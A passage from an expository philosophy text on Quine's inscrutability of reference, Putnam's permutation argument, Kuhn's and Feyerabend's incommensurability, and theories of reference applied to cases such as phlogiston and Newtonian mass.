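Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Exactly two things are cities" stays true, although the two things are now Paris and the Nile. "Cairo is Paris" stays false, because a one-to-one mapping never sends two objects to the same object. If we add "flows through" to the language, we have to reassign it too. It used to hold between the Nile and Cairo and now holds between Cairo and Paris, so "The Nile flows through Cairo" is still true.

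Quine also used mappings to objects of a quite different sort. In one of his examples, we can take the name of a cat, Tabitha, to refer to the entire cosmos apart from her, provided we reinterpret every other term for a body in the same way. Speakers still say "There's a cat" when they see a cat, and all the logical links between their sentences remain.

### Putnam's general form

The permuted reading of "is a city" preserves only the actual truth values of sentences. Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that we can't rule it out by also considering which sentences would be true if things were different.

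Let I be the intended interpretation of a language. For each possible world w, choose a permutation π of the objects in w, that is, a one-to-one mapping of those objects onto themselves. Define a new interpretation J as follows:

- If a name refers to x in w under I, it refers to π(x) in w under J.
- If a predicate applies to x in w under I, it applies to π(x) in w under J, and to nothing else. A relation that holds between x and y under I holds between π(x) and π(y) under J.

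Suppose the name a refers to x under I. Under J, a refers to π(x), and F applies to π(x) exactly when F applies to x under I. So "a is F" has the same truth value under both interpretations. "Something is F" also keeps its truth value, because every object in the world is π of some object. So in every possible world, the same sentences are true under I and J. The two interpretations can differ whenever at least one predicate applies, in some world, to some objects but not all, and every useful language has such a predicate.

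In his own example, Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat". In worlds where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meaning. In all other worlds, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. Since no cherry is on a quark, the reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat, even though in our world it is about cherries.

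One reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that J also reinterprets the word "causes", so "Words refer to what causes their use" is true under J as well. His critics objected that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, whatever the word "causes" refers to. David Lewis objected similarly, but his own answer was that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates.

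"Gavagai" is a harder case for causal theories of reference. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, points out that rabbits, their stages and their parts are all in the same places, and that anything causally connected to a rabbit is usually connected to the others too. A causal theory can rule out the cosmos apart from Tabitha as a referent and still leave open whether "gavagai" refers to a rabbit or a rabbit stage.

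### Reference relative to a background language

These arguments also apply to our own language. Given two manuals for translating a foreign language, we could translate English into it with one and back into English with the other, and so reinterpret our own words. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine accepted that reference then seems to become nonsense in our own language as well as in foreign ones.

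Quine answered this problem by comparing reference to position. An object has a position only relative to a frame of reference. Similarly, Quine held that we can say what a word refers to only by translating it into a background language. We can ask what the words of that language refer to only by bringing in another. In practice we stop by taking the words of our own language at face value, and by that standard "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

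Quine also gave an example from a real language, Japanese, in which the phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a particle for counting animals and a noun. A linguist can attach the particle to the numeral, so that the noun applies to individual oxen. Or she can treat the particle like "head of" in "five head of cattle", so that the noun is a mass term for cattle in general. The whole phrase means the same either way.

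### Is translation worse off than physics?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had described only ordinary underdetermination. Every science goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts for it to discover. McGinn agrees in *Determinacy of Translation*. He thinks people are no more likely to mean undetached rabbit parts by "rabbit" than the next electrons physicists observe are to be positively charged. Both are logically possible, but that doesn't show that anything is indeterminate.

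Quine replied that translation is open in a further way. Physicists may never find out which of two theories is true, but even if all the physical facts were settled, both translation manuals would still fit them. He held that an analytical hypothesis therefore has no "objective matter to be right or wrong about". Hossein Khani connects this to Quine's physicalism, the view that nothing in the world can differ without some physical difference.

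The reply requires that reference is not an undiscovered natural relation. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) argues that Quine would otherwise come close to contradicting himself. He says his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but allows that we could correctly interpret a neighbour's "rabbit" as referring to cabbages, even if the two speakers did not differ physically in any relevant way. That would be impossible if reference were a relation like gravitational attraction, but Quine didn't understand claims about reference that way.

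Chomsky's objection still has some force. The evidence in *Word and Object* concerns behaviour, but Quine's conclusion covers all physical facts, including facts about brains. Quine was willing to grant that a bilingual's way of translating is somehow "in his nerves", but added that a second bilingual could translate differently while speaking each language exactly as the first does. Chomsky can answer that the two have different brains and that linguists ought to study the difference. Quine set it aside because he was interested in public usage, which people learn by observing each other. That is a choice about what should count as meaning, and he needs a further argument that facts about brains couldn't decide between rival translation manuals.

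Even so, it isn't clear how such facts could settle reference by themselves. A brain scan might show that a speaker has a single mental category for rabbits, but we would still need a theory of reference to establish that the category stands for rabbits rather than for something correlated with them.

### Words in combination

Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the odd translations fail once we combine words. Suppose that "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and that the speaker also has a word for "white". As Williams sets out the problem, that word might apply to any of the following, and each causes trouble:

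- White things. Then a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "There is a white gavagai" true, because the foot is white and is a rabbit part. The speaker would dissent.
- Parts of white rabbits. This gives the right result for rabbits but the wrong one for white houses.
- Parts of white things of any kind. This works for houses, but the white foot causes trouble again, because its toes are parts of a white thing and are also rabbit parts.

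Jerry Fodor made a related objection with the word for "ear". If "rabbit" applies to rabbit parts and "ear" to ear parts, then both words apply to an attached ear, so "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true.

Quine could reply to Evans, because he allowed a manual to translate one word differently in different contexts. It could translate "white" as "part of a white rabbit" next to "gavagai" and as plain "white" next to "house". Evans thought that a theory of meaning should be simple, and a manual full of such exceptions is not. Quine would probably have agreed that the simpler manual is preferable but denied that its simplicity makes it true.

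Fodor's case is more awkward for Quine. It relies on little more than the sentence "This is a rabbit and this is an ear", and Quine had already conceded that linguists can identify "and" from assent and dissent. A defender of Quine would have to say that "this" refers to different things in the two halves of the sentence, which looks like a trick to save the translation.

Translation in terms of rabbit stages is easier to defend than translation in terms of rabbit parts. Evans argued that a language about stages couldn't handle tense, since a momentary stage that exists now was never running earlier. Williams gives a semantics in which a present stage "was running" if an earlier stage of the same rabbit ran. Counting raises a similar problem, because a hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains infinitely many momentary stages. Williams's solution is to count all the stages of one rabbit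 as one.

He doubts, however, that anyone can prove stages or parts equivalent to whole rabbits for every sentence, as Putnam could for permutations. A rabbit has many parts, so no one-to-one mapping can replace it with them. Defenders of these translations have to test them construction by construction. Evans's method can therefore refute a particular translation, but it doesn't affect the permutation argument, which reinterprets every predicate at once and preserves the truth value of every combination. To exclude permutations, a critic needs a constraint on reference that goes beyond the truth of sentences.

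### Do we know what we mean?

Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, argues that if Quine's behaviourist assumptions are right, there is no difference, even for the speaker, between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage. Searle holds that speakers know from their own case that there is a difference, and concludes that Quine's behaviourism is false. Simon Blackburn similarly objected that speakers know what they refer to when they say that rabbits are good to eat, however indeterminate the reference may look to an outsider.

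Blackburn would confine indeterminacy to translation between people. Hossein Khani explains why Quine can't accept this. If the linguist's own words have determinate meanings, the foreign speaker's words presumably do too, and the linguist's only problem is to find out what they mean. The indeterminacy of translation would then be a problem about evidence, as Chomsky said it was.

Quine can still grant much of what Searle takes to be obvious. English speakers use "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" differently. They say that rabbits live for years and that momentary rabbit stages do not, and any acceptable reinterpretation of English has to keep both claims true. Permutations do this because they never merge two different extensions. A speaker can also truly say, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits." But this sentence stays true if we permute "rabbits" and "mean" along with everything else, so it can't help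 us choose between the interpretations.

Searle would reply that his knowledge doesn't depend on any sentence, because he is directly aware of what he means. The real disagreement is over whether introspection gives us this kind of knowledge. If it does, Quine left some facts about meaning out of his evidence. Hossein Khani proposes that Quine could accept that speakers have a special authority about what they mean, if that authority is explained in a way that stays neutral about whether determinate meanings exist.

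### What this implies for ranking ontologies

If reference is inscrutable, there is no fact about which of several structurally identical ontologies a speaker has. Few ontologies are structurally identical, so inscrutability allows very few ties between them. A proxy function keeps the truth value of every sentence, including the false ones. "Whales breathe through gills" is false on the usual reading and on every permuted one, so nobody can rescue a bad theory by changing what its terms refer to in this way.

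Permuting a language's terms also leaves its usefulness unchanged. If speakers of Calendar, who sort sea animals by the day they were born, permuted all their terms, their categories still wouldn't help them predict what an animal eats. Permuted biology would predict exactly what ordinary biology does. A one-to-one mapping also can't turn a world of three objects into a world of seven, so the argument doesn't show that people who count differently have equally good ontologies.

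Quine could accept the inscrutability of reference and still rank physical objects above Homer's gods. In *Word and Object* he held that people have to assess claims from inside the theory of the world they currently accept, but that they can still call those claims true or false without qualification, even if they later change their minds.

If the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, that would matter more for ranking theories. One acceptable translation manual could turn a foreign theory into one we consider true, while another could turn it into one we consider false, so the theory's rank would depend on the manual. Even then, we could translate the sentences that speakers use to report what they see, and compare how well the foreign theory and our own predict those observations.

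## Kuhn and Feyerabend on theories with no common measure

Quine argued that many translation manuals could fit everything a foreign speaker says. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, thought Quine's arguments could just as well support the opposite conclusion. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he suggested that old scientific texts often contain statements that have no exact translation. In 1962 he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had separately used the word "incommensurable" for theories that lack such a translation.

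Kuhn and Feyerabend took the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea back to Euclid. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into each of them a whole number of times. No unit does this for the side and the diagonal of a square. Suppose one did, and take the longest such unit, so that the side is m units long and the diagonal n. Then m and n can't both be even, or a unit twice as long would also fit. By Pythagoras's theorem n² = 2m², so n is even. If n = 2k, then m² = 2k², so m is even too, which is a contradiction.

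The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, but we can still compare them. The diagonal is longer, and we can calculate the ratio between them to as many decimal places as we like. Kuhn came to insist that theories with no common measure can also be compared.

### Three changes in a scientific revolution

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and model solutions to problems. When they meet too many problems they can't solve within it, some propose a rival paradigm, and if the field adopts the rival, a revolution has occurred. Kuhn called the paradigms before and after a revolution incommensurable, and he used the word to cover three changes.

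Scientists change their minds about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. The followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's theory didn't, so many of them rejected it. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating the question as scientific, until general relativity answered it.

Scientists also change their concepts. They keep many of the old words but relate them to one another in new ways and sometimes apply them to different things. Physicists who accepted Einstein's theory, for example, had to revise their concepts of space, time, matter and force together.

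Finally, Kuhn thought that scientists working under competing paradigms see different things. An Aristotelian who watched a weight swinging on a string saw a falling body held back by the string, while a Newtonian saw a pendulum. The chemist Claude Berthollet saw a compound whose ingredients could vary in proportion where Joseph Proust saw only a mixture. Kuhn wrote that supporters of competing paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds" (quoted in Sankey 2006, *Incommensurability*). He admitted that he couldn't explain in what sense this was so.

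These three claims are hard to assess together because they need different evidence. Two scientists can share all their concepts and still disagree about which problems matter. Training may affect what people see in a swinging weight, but that would be a fact about perception. Like Goodman's conflicting versions, it wouldn't show that there are two worlds. The Kuhn scholar Paul Hoyningen-Huene proposes a milder reading, in which the world as scientists experience it changes with the paradigm while an unknowable world behind it stays the same.

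Many readers took Kuhn to mean that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution have no shared basis for choosing rationally between their theories. Kuhn rejected this reading, and over the next three decades he narrowed incommensurability to a claim about vocabulary, which he treated as separate from scientists' standards for choosing theories. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, still attributes to both Kuhn and Feyerabend the view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all".

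### Kinds that may not overlap

Kuhn first encountered the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when he found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed absurd. They began to make sense once he realized that the word translated as "motion" covers any change from one state to another, including a child's growth as well as a stone's fall. He concluded that he had been reading modern meanings into the text.

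In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) traced incommensurability to kind terms. These are roughly the nouns that can take "a" or "an", such as "dog" and "planet", together with words for stuff, such as "gold". People learn many of these terms in contrast sets. To master "liquid", a person must also learn to tell liquids from solids and gases, and a child who learns what swans are must learn that they are not ducks.

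Other scientific terms have no contrast set, and students learn them together with laws. To learn Newton's use of "force", they look at examples such as muscular effort and stretched springs. They also have to unlearn the idea that a thrown stone needs a force to keep it moving but a falling one doesn't. Newton's first law helps them do this by stating that only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs no force. When they measure forces with a spring balance, they rely on two more laws: that the spring pulls on the weight as hard as the weight pulls on the spring, and that the force grows in proportion to the stretch. By the time they can use the word, they have learned a good deal of physics, and Kuhn thought that nobody could separate this knowledge of the world from their knowledge of what the word means.

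Kuhn's central claim about kind terms is that two of them can't apply to any of the same things unless one kind contains the other (the no-overlap principle). Dogs and mammals can overlap because all dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat. The platypus has fur and produces milk, but it also has a beak and lays eggs. European naturalists who encountered it could not simply put it in two categories, and biologists eventually had to redesign part of the classification.

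Kuhn's best-known example relies on the same principle. Ptolemy's astronomy put the earth at the centre of the universe and Copernicus's put the sun there, but both have a kind called "planet".

| | Ptolemaic classification | Copernican classification |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | star |
| Earth | not a planet (the centre) | planet |
| Moon | planet | satellite of the earth |
| Mars | planet | planet |

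Mars belongs to both kinds, the sun and moon only to Ptolemy's, and the earth only to Copernicus's. Because the kinds overlap and neither contains the other, a Ptolemaic astronomer couldn't state Copernicus's claim that planets orbit the sun just by adding a new word for Copernicus's kind. He would have to replace his old category. By this test, the two meanings of "fish" in the whale case are not incommensurable, since everything modern speakers call a fish was also a fish in the older usage.

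The Ptolemaic astronomer can get round the difficulty by saying that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all travel around the sun. He can state this without believing it, and it covers most of his disagreement with the Copernican. Kuhn could reply that a list of planets doesn't capture the kind "planet". Someone who believes that planets orbit the sun also expects any undiscovered planet, as Uranus then was, to do so, and the list doesn't support that expectation. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than being unable to communicate.

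The principle is also too strong as a general rule about nouns. The kinds "dog" and "pet" overlap, though neither contains the other, and this confuses nobody. The principle works better for kinds that come with laws. If being a planet means circling the earth in one classification and circling the sun in the other, anyone who puts Mars in both kinds will expect it to do both. But the conflict then comes from the laws rather than the overlap. A modern astronomer can group all the bodies that wander against the stars, including the sun and moon, as long as she doesn't assume that they circle the earth.

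### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn meant something stricter by "translation" than what professional translators do. He meant applying a manual of Quine's kind, which gives a replacement for each expression in each context and always preserves truth value. He borrowed an everyday example of how such translation fails from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette". Whenever "The cat sat on the mat" is true, a French speaker can describe the situation with one of these words, but according to Lyons no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations where the English one is.

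French speakers can easily understand what a mat is. Kuhn accepted that with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can understand anything people say in another. But he thought the speaker does this by learning the other language, as Quine's linguist does when she lives among the people who say "gavagai". If she succeeds, she becomes bilingual, but she may still be unable to translate everything she now understands.

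A historian who studies Aristotle is in the same position. Aristotle denied that there could be a void. He took a thing's place to be the inner surface of whatever surrounds it, so for him an empty place was close to a contradiction, although his denial looks to us like a mistaken prediction about vacuum pumps. To see why his claim was reasonable, we have to learn how he used "place", "body" and "motion" together. McDowell (2025) adds that this requires knowing which problems the old classification was meant to solve.

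One might object that the last paragraph explained Aristotle's claim in modern English, so modern English must be able to express it. Davidson made a similar complaint about Kuhn. Kuhn answered that historians do add old terms to their language, but have to keep them separate from the rest and use them only to talk about the past. This seems fair, since a teacher can explain a concept over several paragraphs without producing a phrase that could replace the word in every sentence. But the answer also makes untranslatability much less dramatic, since it now means only that the explanation is long and that the new word can't be used in some conversations.

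Bilingual speakers have to remember which community they are talking to. If a historian used "planet" in Ptolemy's sense at a modern astronomy conference, the audience would think she was making a different claim from the one she meant, and evidence for one claim need not be evidence for the other.

### How Kuhn thought theories could be compared

Kuhn thought that scientists evaluate particular changes to their beliefs rather than compare a whole theory with the world. They ask whether a change would make their beliefs better for solving the problems they work on, while holding most of their other beliefs fixed. They may give up some of those other beliefs later, but sharing them for now is enough for the comparison. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers, for example, agreed on how to record where Mars appears among the stars on a given night, and could check either theory's predictions against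 the record.

Kuhn held that the vocabularies of any two communities differ only in places. They must overlap in major ways, since otherwise no member of one community could ever start learning the other's vocabulary.

Kuhn held that we evaluate a statement in two steps. We first ask whether it can be true or false at all, which depends on the vocabulary in use. If it can, we ask whether the evidence supports it, using the usual rules of evidence. Ptolemy's vocabulary cannot express the Copernican claim that planets orbit the sun, so in that vocabulary the claim is neither true nor false. In the *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last book, Mladenović (2022) reports that Kuhn denied being a relativist about truth but accepted that he was one about "effability", or what people are able to say.

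Conceptual relativists need a claim that both schemes can express, so untranslatable claims are a problem for them but not for Kuhn. His position is closer to Carnap's, since both thought that people can't accept a vocabulary as true or reject it as false, although it may suit some purposes better than others.

When Kuhn died in 1996, he had drafted five of the nine chapters he planned for a book on these questions, and part of a sixth. They appeared in 2022 as *The Plurality of Worlds*. Kuhn treated incommensurability as local but very common. It can arise between any two languages. It can also arise between neighbouring sciences, because a revolution usually splits a field into specialties with their own vocabularies, rather as one species splits into two. He also thought that scientists who live through a revolution can always understand their opponents, and that the change looks sudden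 and complete only to historians who compare theories from centuries apart.

Kuhn looked to psychology to explain how people can learn each other's vocabularies. He drew on experiments suggesting that infants are born with flexible abilities to track objects and sort them into kinds. Everyone shares these abilities, so anyone can learn a second vocabulary with its own kinds, even if some of its sentences have no exact translation into the first.

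He also gave his remark about different worlds a clearer meaning. He thought that a vocabulary gives its speakers a range of possible worlds they can describe, and that scientists then try to find out which of these is the actual one. Ptolemaic astronomers could ask whether Venus is closer to the earth than the sun is, but they couldn't ask which planets are closer to the sun than the earth is, if that means treating the earth as one of the planets. After a revolution, scientists can consider possibilities that their predecessors couldn't state. This claim is much more modest than the one he made in 1962, and easier to believe.

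Kuhn still denied that the world comes sorted into kinds for science to discover. According to Mladenović, he thought the world limits which vocabularies are useful but doesn't favour a single one. The claim that the world sets limits seems well supported, since naturalists had to change their classification to fit the platypus. The claim that no vocabulary is best overall has less support. Kuhn pointed to the variety of human languages, but people can differ in how they sort things even if one way is best. He meant to deal with truth and reality in the last part of the book, for which he left only notes.

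### Feyerabend and the falling ball

Feyerabend (1962) reached the idea differently, by attacking a common view of scientific progress in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*. On this view, which he found in Ernest Nagel and Carl Hempel, a new theory explains an old one if the old laws follow logically from it. The deduction works only if the words in the old laws keep their meanings, and Feyerabend argued that the most general theories can't meet this condition.

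Feyerabend's example was the medieval theory of impetus. Aristotle held that a thing moves only while something moves it, which makes it hard to explain why a stone keeps going after it leaves the hand. Impetus theorists answered that the hand puts an inner force, the impetus, into the stone, and that air resistance and weight gradually use it up. In empty space nothing would use it up, so the stone would travel at constant speed forever. Newton's first law gives the same prediction, but Feyerabend considered the ways of connecting the two theories and found that none of them allows Newton's theory to explain the law that impetus stays constant in empty space.

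- We might say that impetus is momentum, the mass of a body multiplied by its velocity. The numbers match, but impetus is what makes the stone move, while Feyerabend took momentum to be a result of its motion.
- We might say that impetus is a Newtonian force. But force equals mass times acceleration, and a stone at constant speed has no acceleration, so the force is zero when the impetus should be greater than zero.
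- We might suppose that the stone is moving through air, which would require a force to keep its speed constant. But the law was about empty space.
- We might leave both words undefined and add the hypothesis that wherever there is momentum there is an equal amount of impetus. An impetus theorist could accept this, but a Newtonian couldn't, because it implies that something is pushing the stone.

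Feyerabend's case against deduction is strong, but it is less clear that a Newtonian can't express the old concept of impetus. She can describe a force that acts inside an isolated body and keeps it moving at constant speed, and add that there is no such force. Feyerabend remarked that we use the concept of a unicorn when we deny that unicorns exist. He ruled out a Newtonian definition on which moving stones have impetus, but that leaves room for a definition on which nothing has it.

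He also claimed that the meanings of observation reports change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "The ball fell down". To an impetus theorist, it means that the ball's impetus pushed it down toward its natural place, while to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball toward the earth's centre of mass. If an impetus theorist says that the ball fell down and a Newtonian says that it did not, they only appear to contradict each other, because the Newtonian is denying only that gravity pulled the ball down, which the impetus theorist never said.

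Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when they are deductively disjoint, meaning that neither follows from the other and no prediction of one can agree with or contradict a prediction of the other. This happens because their basic principles give the shared words incompatible meanings. He applied the term only to very general theories, such as Newton's mechanics, and not to simple generalisations such as "All ravens are black". His claim is about logic, whereas Kuhn's later account is about how people sort things into kinds.

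The falling ball doesn't seem to support such a strong claim. Both observers can say that the ball was in someone's hand and is now on the floor, and mean the same thing. They disagree about why it fell, but their explanations are probably not part of what "fell down" means, since someone with no theory of falling can still report that a ball fell.

### Whether incommensurable theories can conflict

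If two theories give completely different meanings to all their words, it is hard to see how they could disagree, just as people who used "fish" in two senses did not disagree about whales. Sankey notes that, for this reason, Dudley Shapere asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals at all. The objection is especially awkward for Feyerabend, who wrote both that such theories might have no comparable consequences and that the principles of impetus theory and Newton's physics are inconsistent.

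Feyerabend replied that the theories conflict over what exists. If Newton's theory is true, nothing has impetus, and in general a new theory of this kind implies that the old concepts apply to nothing, so the two theories can't both be true. He is right about Newton and impetus, but only because the Newtonian claim "No body needs a cause to keep it moving at constant speed" denies something that the impetus theorist asserts. If "body", "cause" and "moving" also differed in meaning, the conflict would disappear. Feyerabend saw part of this difficulty. He considered the objection that "force" has different meanings in the two theories, and suggested using "cause" instead. If a critic claimed that "cause" had changed its meaning as well, Feyerabend said, that would only support his conclusion that Newtonians can't define impetus. Such a change would support that conclusion, but it would also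 leave him without a reason to call the theories inconsistent.

Feyerabend also argued that an experiment can decide between two theories even if their predictions never contradict each other. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Scientists had known about it for decades without treating it as a problem for classical thermodynamics, a theory of heat that did not involve atoms. Einstein then used the theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict how far the grains should wander, and Jean Perrin's measurements confirmed the prediction. The jiggling counted against the classical theory, which could not explain it, only after this confirmation. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome rivals to a successful theory, because they may need a rival to discover which facts the theory can't explain.

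This is a good account of how a test can work, and the example is convincing. But supporters of both theories had to agree about how far the grains had moved. Feyerabend could reply that they need only make the same report when they look through the same microscope, even if they mean different things by it, much as Quine's linguist and the native speaker respond to the same rabbit. On his view, a sentence is an observation report because observers utter it in certain circumstances, and its meaning comes from their theory. Matching reports would be enough to check each theory's predictions, but not to show that one theory denies what the other asserts.

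Kuhn's later view gives a better answer, because he no longer thought that meanings differ completely. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers differ over what counts as a planet, but they can both use "Mars", "the sun" and "travels around", so they can disagree about whether Mars travels around the sun. The original objection therefore succeeds against theories that share no meanings, but neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend produced a convincing example of such a pair.

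## Comparing theories that do not share a vocabulary

Scientific realists hold that successful theories describe a world that exists independently of them. Their reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend goes further than pointing to the words that rival theories share. They argue that two theories can contradict each other even if their words differ in meaning, as long as the words refer to the same things.

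### Same reference, different meaning

Israel Scheffler made this reply in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He relied on the distinction between a term's sense, roughly the way it presents a thing, and its reference, the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one person claims that the morning star has a moon and another that the evening star has none, they can't both be right, even if neither knows that the two are the same planet.

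Scheffler's reply works only where reference stays the same, and Sankey objects that reference sometimes changes too. Ptolemy applied the word "planet" to the sun, but Copernicus did not. False theories raise another worry. If "electron" refers to whatever fits an early theory of electrons, and nothing fits that theory exactly, then the word referred to nothing when early physicists used it.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered an account of reference that avoids this result. Someone names a thing in its presence, other people learn the name from her, and each later speaker refers to that thing through the chain of earlier uses. Putnam applied the idea to kinds. "Water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call water, so people were referring to H₂O long before they knew any chemistry. Two theorists can therefore hold completely different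 beliefs about water and still contradict each other.

Sankey lists three difficulties for this theory:

- A sample belongs to many kinds at once. Someone who points at a glass of water also points at a liquid and at a drink, so she has to describe which sort of kind she means.
- Some terms refer to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for the cause of burning. If that were enough to fix its reference, "phlogiston" might turn out to refer to oxygen. To avoid this, we have to include some of what they believed about phlogiston, such as that it leaves a body as the body burns.
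- Reference can change after a term is introduced. In an example of Gareth Evans's, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and it came to name the island because later speakers misapplied it.

Most recent accounts of reference therefore combine causes with descriptions. Sankey thinks that even these accounts leave little room for rival theories to refer to entirely different things. Two cases from the history of science show how much reference depends on descriptions.

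### Dephlogisticated air

According to the phlogiston theory, a burning body gives off phlogiston into the air, and a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned more brightly than usual. He concluded that the gas contained very little phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and held that burning bodies combine with it.

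There is no phlogiston, but Priestley was surely referring to something when he used the term "dephlogisticated air". He breathed the gas he called by that name and reported that his chest felt light afterwards.

In 1978 Philip Kitcher proposed that the reference of Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" varied from use to use. It referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston has been removed from air. We work out which he meant on a given occasion by asking what best explains his using the term then. On this view, Priestley made true claims about oxygen, including that it supports burning better than ordinary air does, even though his theory of the gas was false.

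Kuhn replied in 1983 that Kitcher had not given a translation. If we write "oxygen" in some of Priestley's sentences and something else in others, we lose his reasons for moving from one sentence to the next. Priestley used a single term because he thought there was a single substance, and his beliefs about phlogiston were part of his argument. Kuhn seems right about this, but Kitcher doesn't need to preserve Priestley's reasoning to show that Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about the same gas. He only needs to identify the gas, and Kuhn granted that historians can often do that.

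### Newton's "mass"

The word "mass" raises a different problem, because it has too many candidate referents. In relativity theory, a body has a proper mass m₀, which is the same for every observer. Some physicists have also used a relativistic mass, which depends on the body's speed v relative to the observer:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. A body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have detected the difference.

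Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about whether Newton meant relativistic mass or proper mass by "mass". Relativistic mass satisfies Newton's principle that momentum is mass times velocity, and proper mass satisfies his principle that a body's mass is the same for every observer, but no quantity satisfies both. Field concluded that "mass" partially referred to each, and that a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both.

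| Newtonian claim | Read as proper mass | Read as relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | True | False | Neither |
| Both of the above | False | False | False |
| Of two bodies at the same speed, the more massive has more momentum | True | True | True |

This indeterminacy is much narrower than Quine's, since it leaves two candidates and has a physical explanation. John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that proper mass is the better candidate, and most physicists today reserve "mass" for it. Whoever is right, we can evaluate many of Newton's claims about mass, so his concept and Einstein's can't be too different to compare.

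But Kitcher and Field both rely on the later theory. Kitcher uses modern chemistry to decide what Priestley was breathing, and Field takes his two candidates from relativity. That is a reasonable way to write history, but it doesn't help someone who has not yet decided between the theories. A chemist in 1780 couldn't argue for oxygen by assuming that Priestley's gas was oxygen.

### What the Brownian motion test requires

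Feyerabend's Brownian motion example concerns scientists who are still undecided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he offered it as an alternative to Karl Popper's account of testing, in which a new theory refutes an old one by making a correct prediction that contradicts one of the old theory's predictions.

According to classical thermodynamics, nothing can keep turning heat into motion if its surroundings are all at the same temperature. A grain that jiggles forever in a glass of water seems to do just that. To demonstrate this directly, physicists would have to measure the grain's energy and the tiny amounts of heat the water loses. Feyerabend held that this was impossible because the thermometer would undergo the same kind of fluctuations, so he thought a rival theory was necessary.

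The molecular theory of heat provided an indirect route. Einstein calculated that the average squared distance a grain travels along a line in time t is 2Dt, where D depends on the temperature, the liquid's viscosity, the grain's size and the number of molecules in a standard quantity of matter. So a grain watched for four times as long typically ends up only twice as far away. Perrin could check this with a microscope and a clock, and use his results to calculate the number of molecules.

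Feyerabend overstated his case in one respect, because the physicist Louis Georges Gouy had already suggested in the 1880s that Brownian motion conflicts with classical thermodynamics. But Gouy attributed the motion to molecules, so he too had the rival theory in mind.

The test required shared ways of measuring distance, time and temperature, but not a shared account of heat. Physicists on both sides had these because they could use the instruments without relying on either theory's account of heat. Such a test is therefore possible whenever the supporters of two theories that differ in some of their concepts can still agree about the measurements. It can't determine how much one success for the new theory should count if the old theory does better elsewhere.

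### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, addressed that problem with five standards that he thought nearly all scientists share:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than the observations it was designed for.
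- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

Scientists who accept all five can still disagree, because the values are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's theory was also more consistent with the accepted physics of the time, which explained falling stones, water pumps and drifting clouds by assuming that the earth stands still.

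Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's on only one measure. It needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, such as why they sometimes seem to go backwards. But an astronomer's job was to calculate where a planet would be on a given night, and that took about as much work in either system.

Two rival theories can also each be more accurate about different things. Lavoisier's theory explained the changes in weight during chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had hardly tried to explain. But phlogiston theorists could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since they thought that every metal contained phlogiston and that the ores lacked it. Lavoisier treated the metals as separate elements and had no comparable explanation. Philosophers call such a loss of explanatory power across a scientific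 revolution "Kuhn loss".

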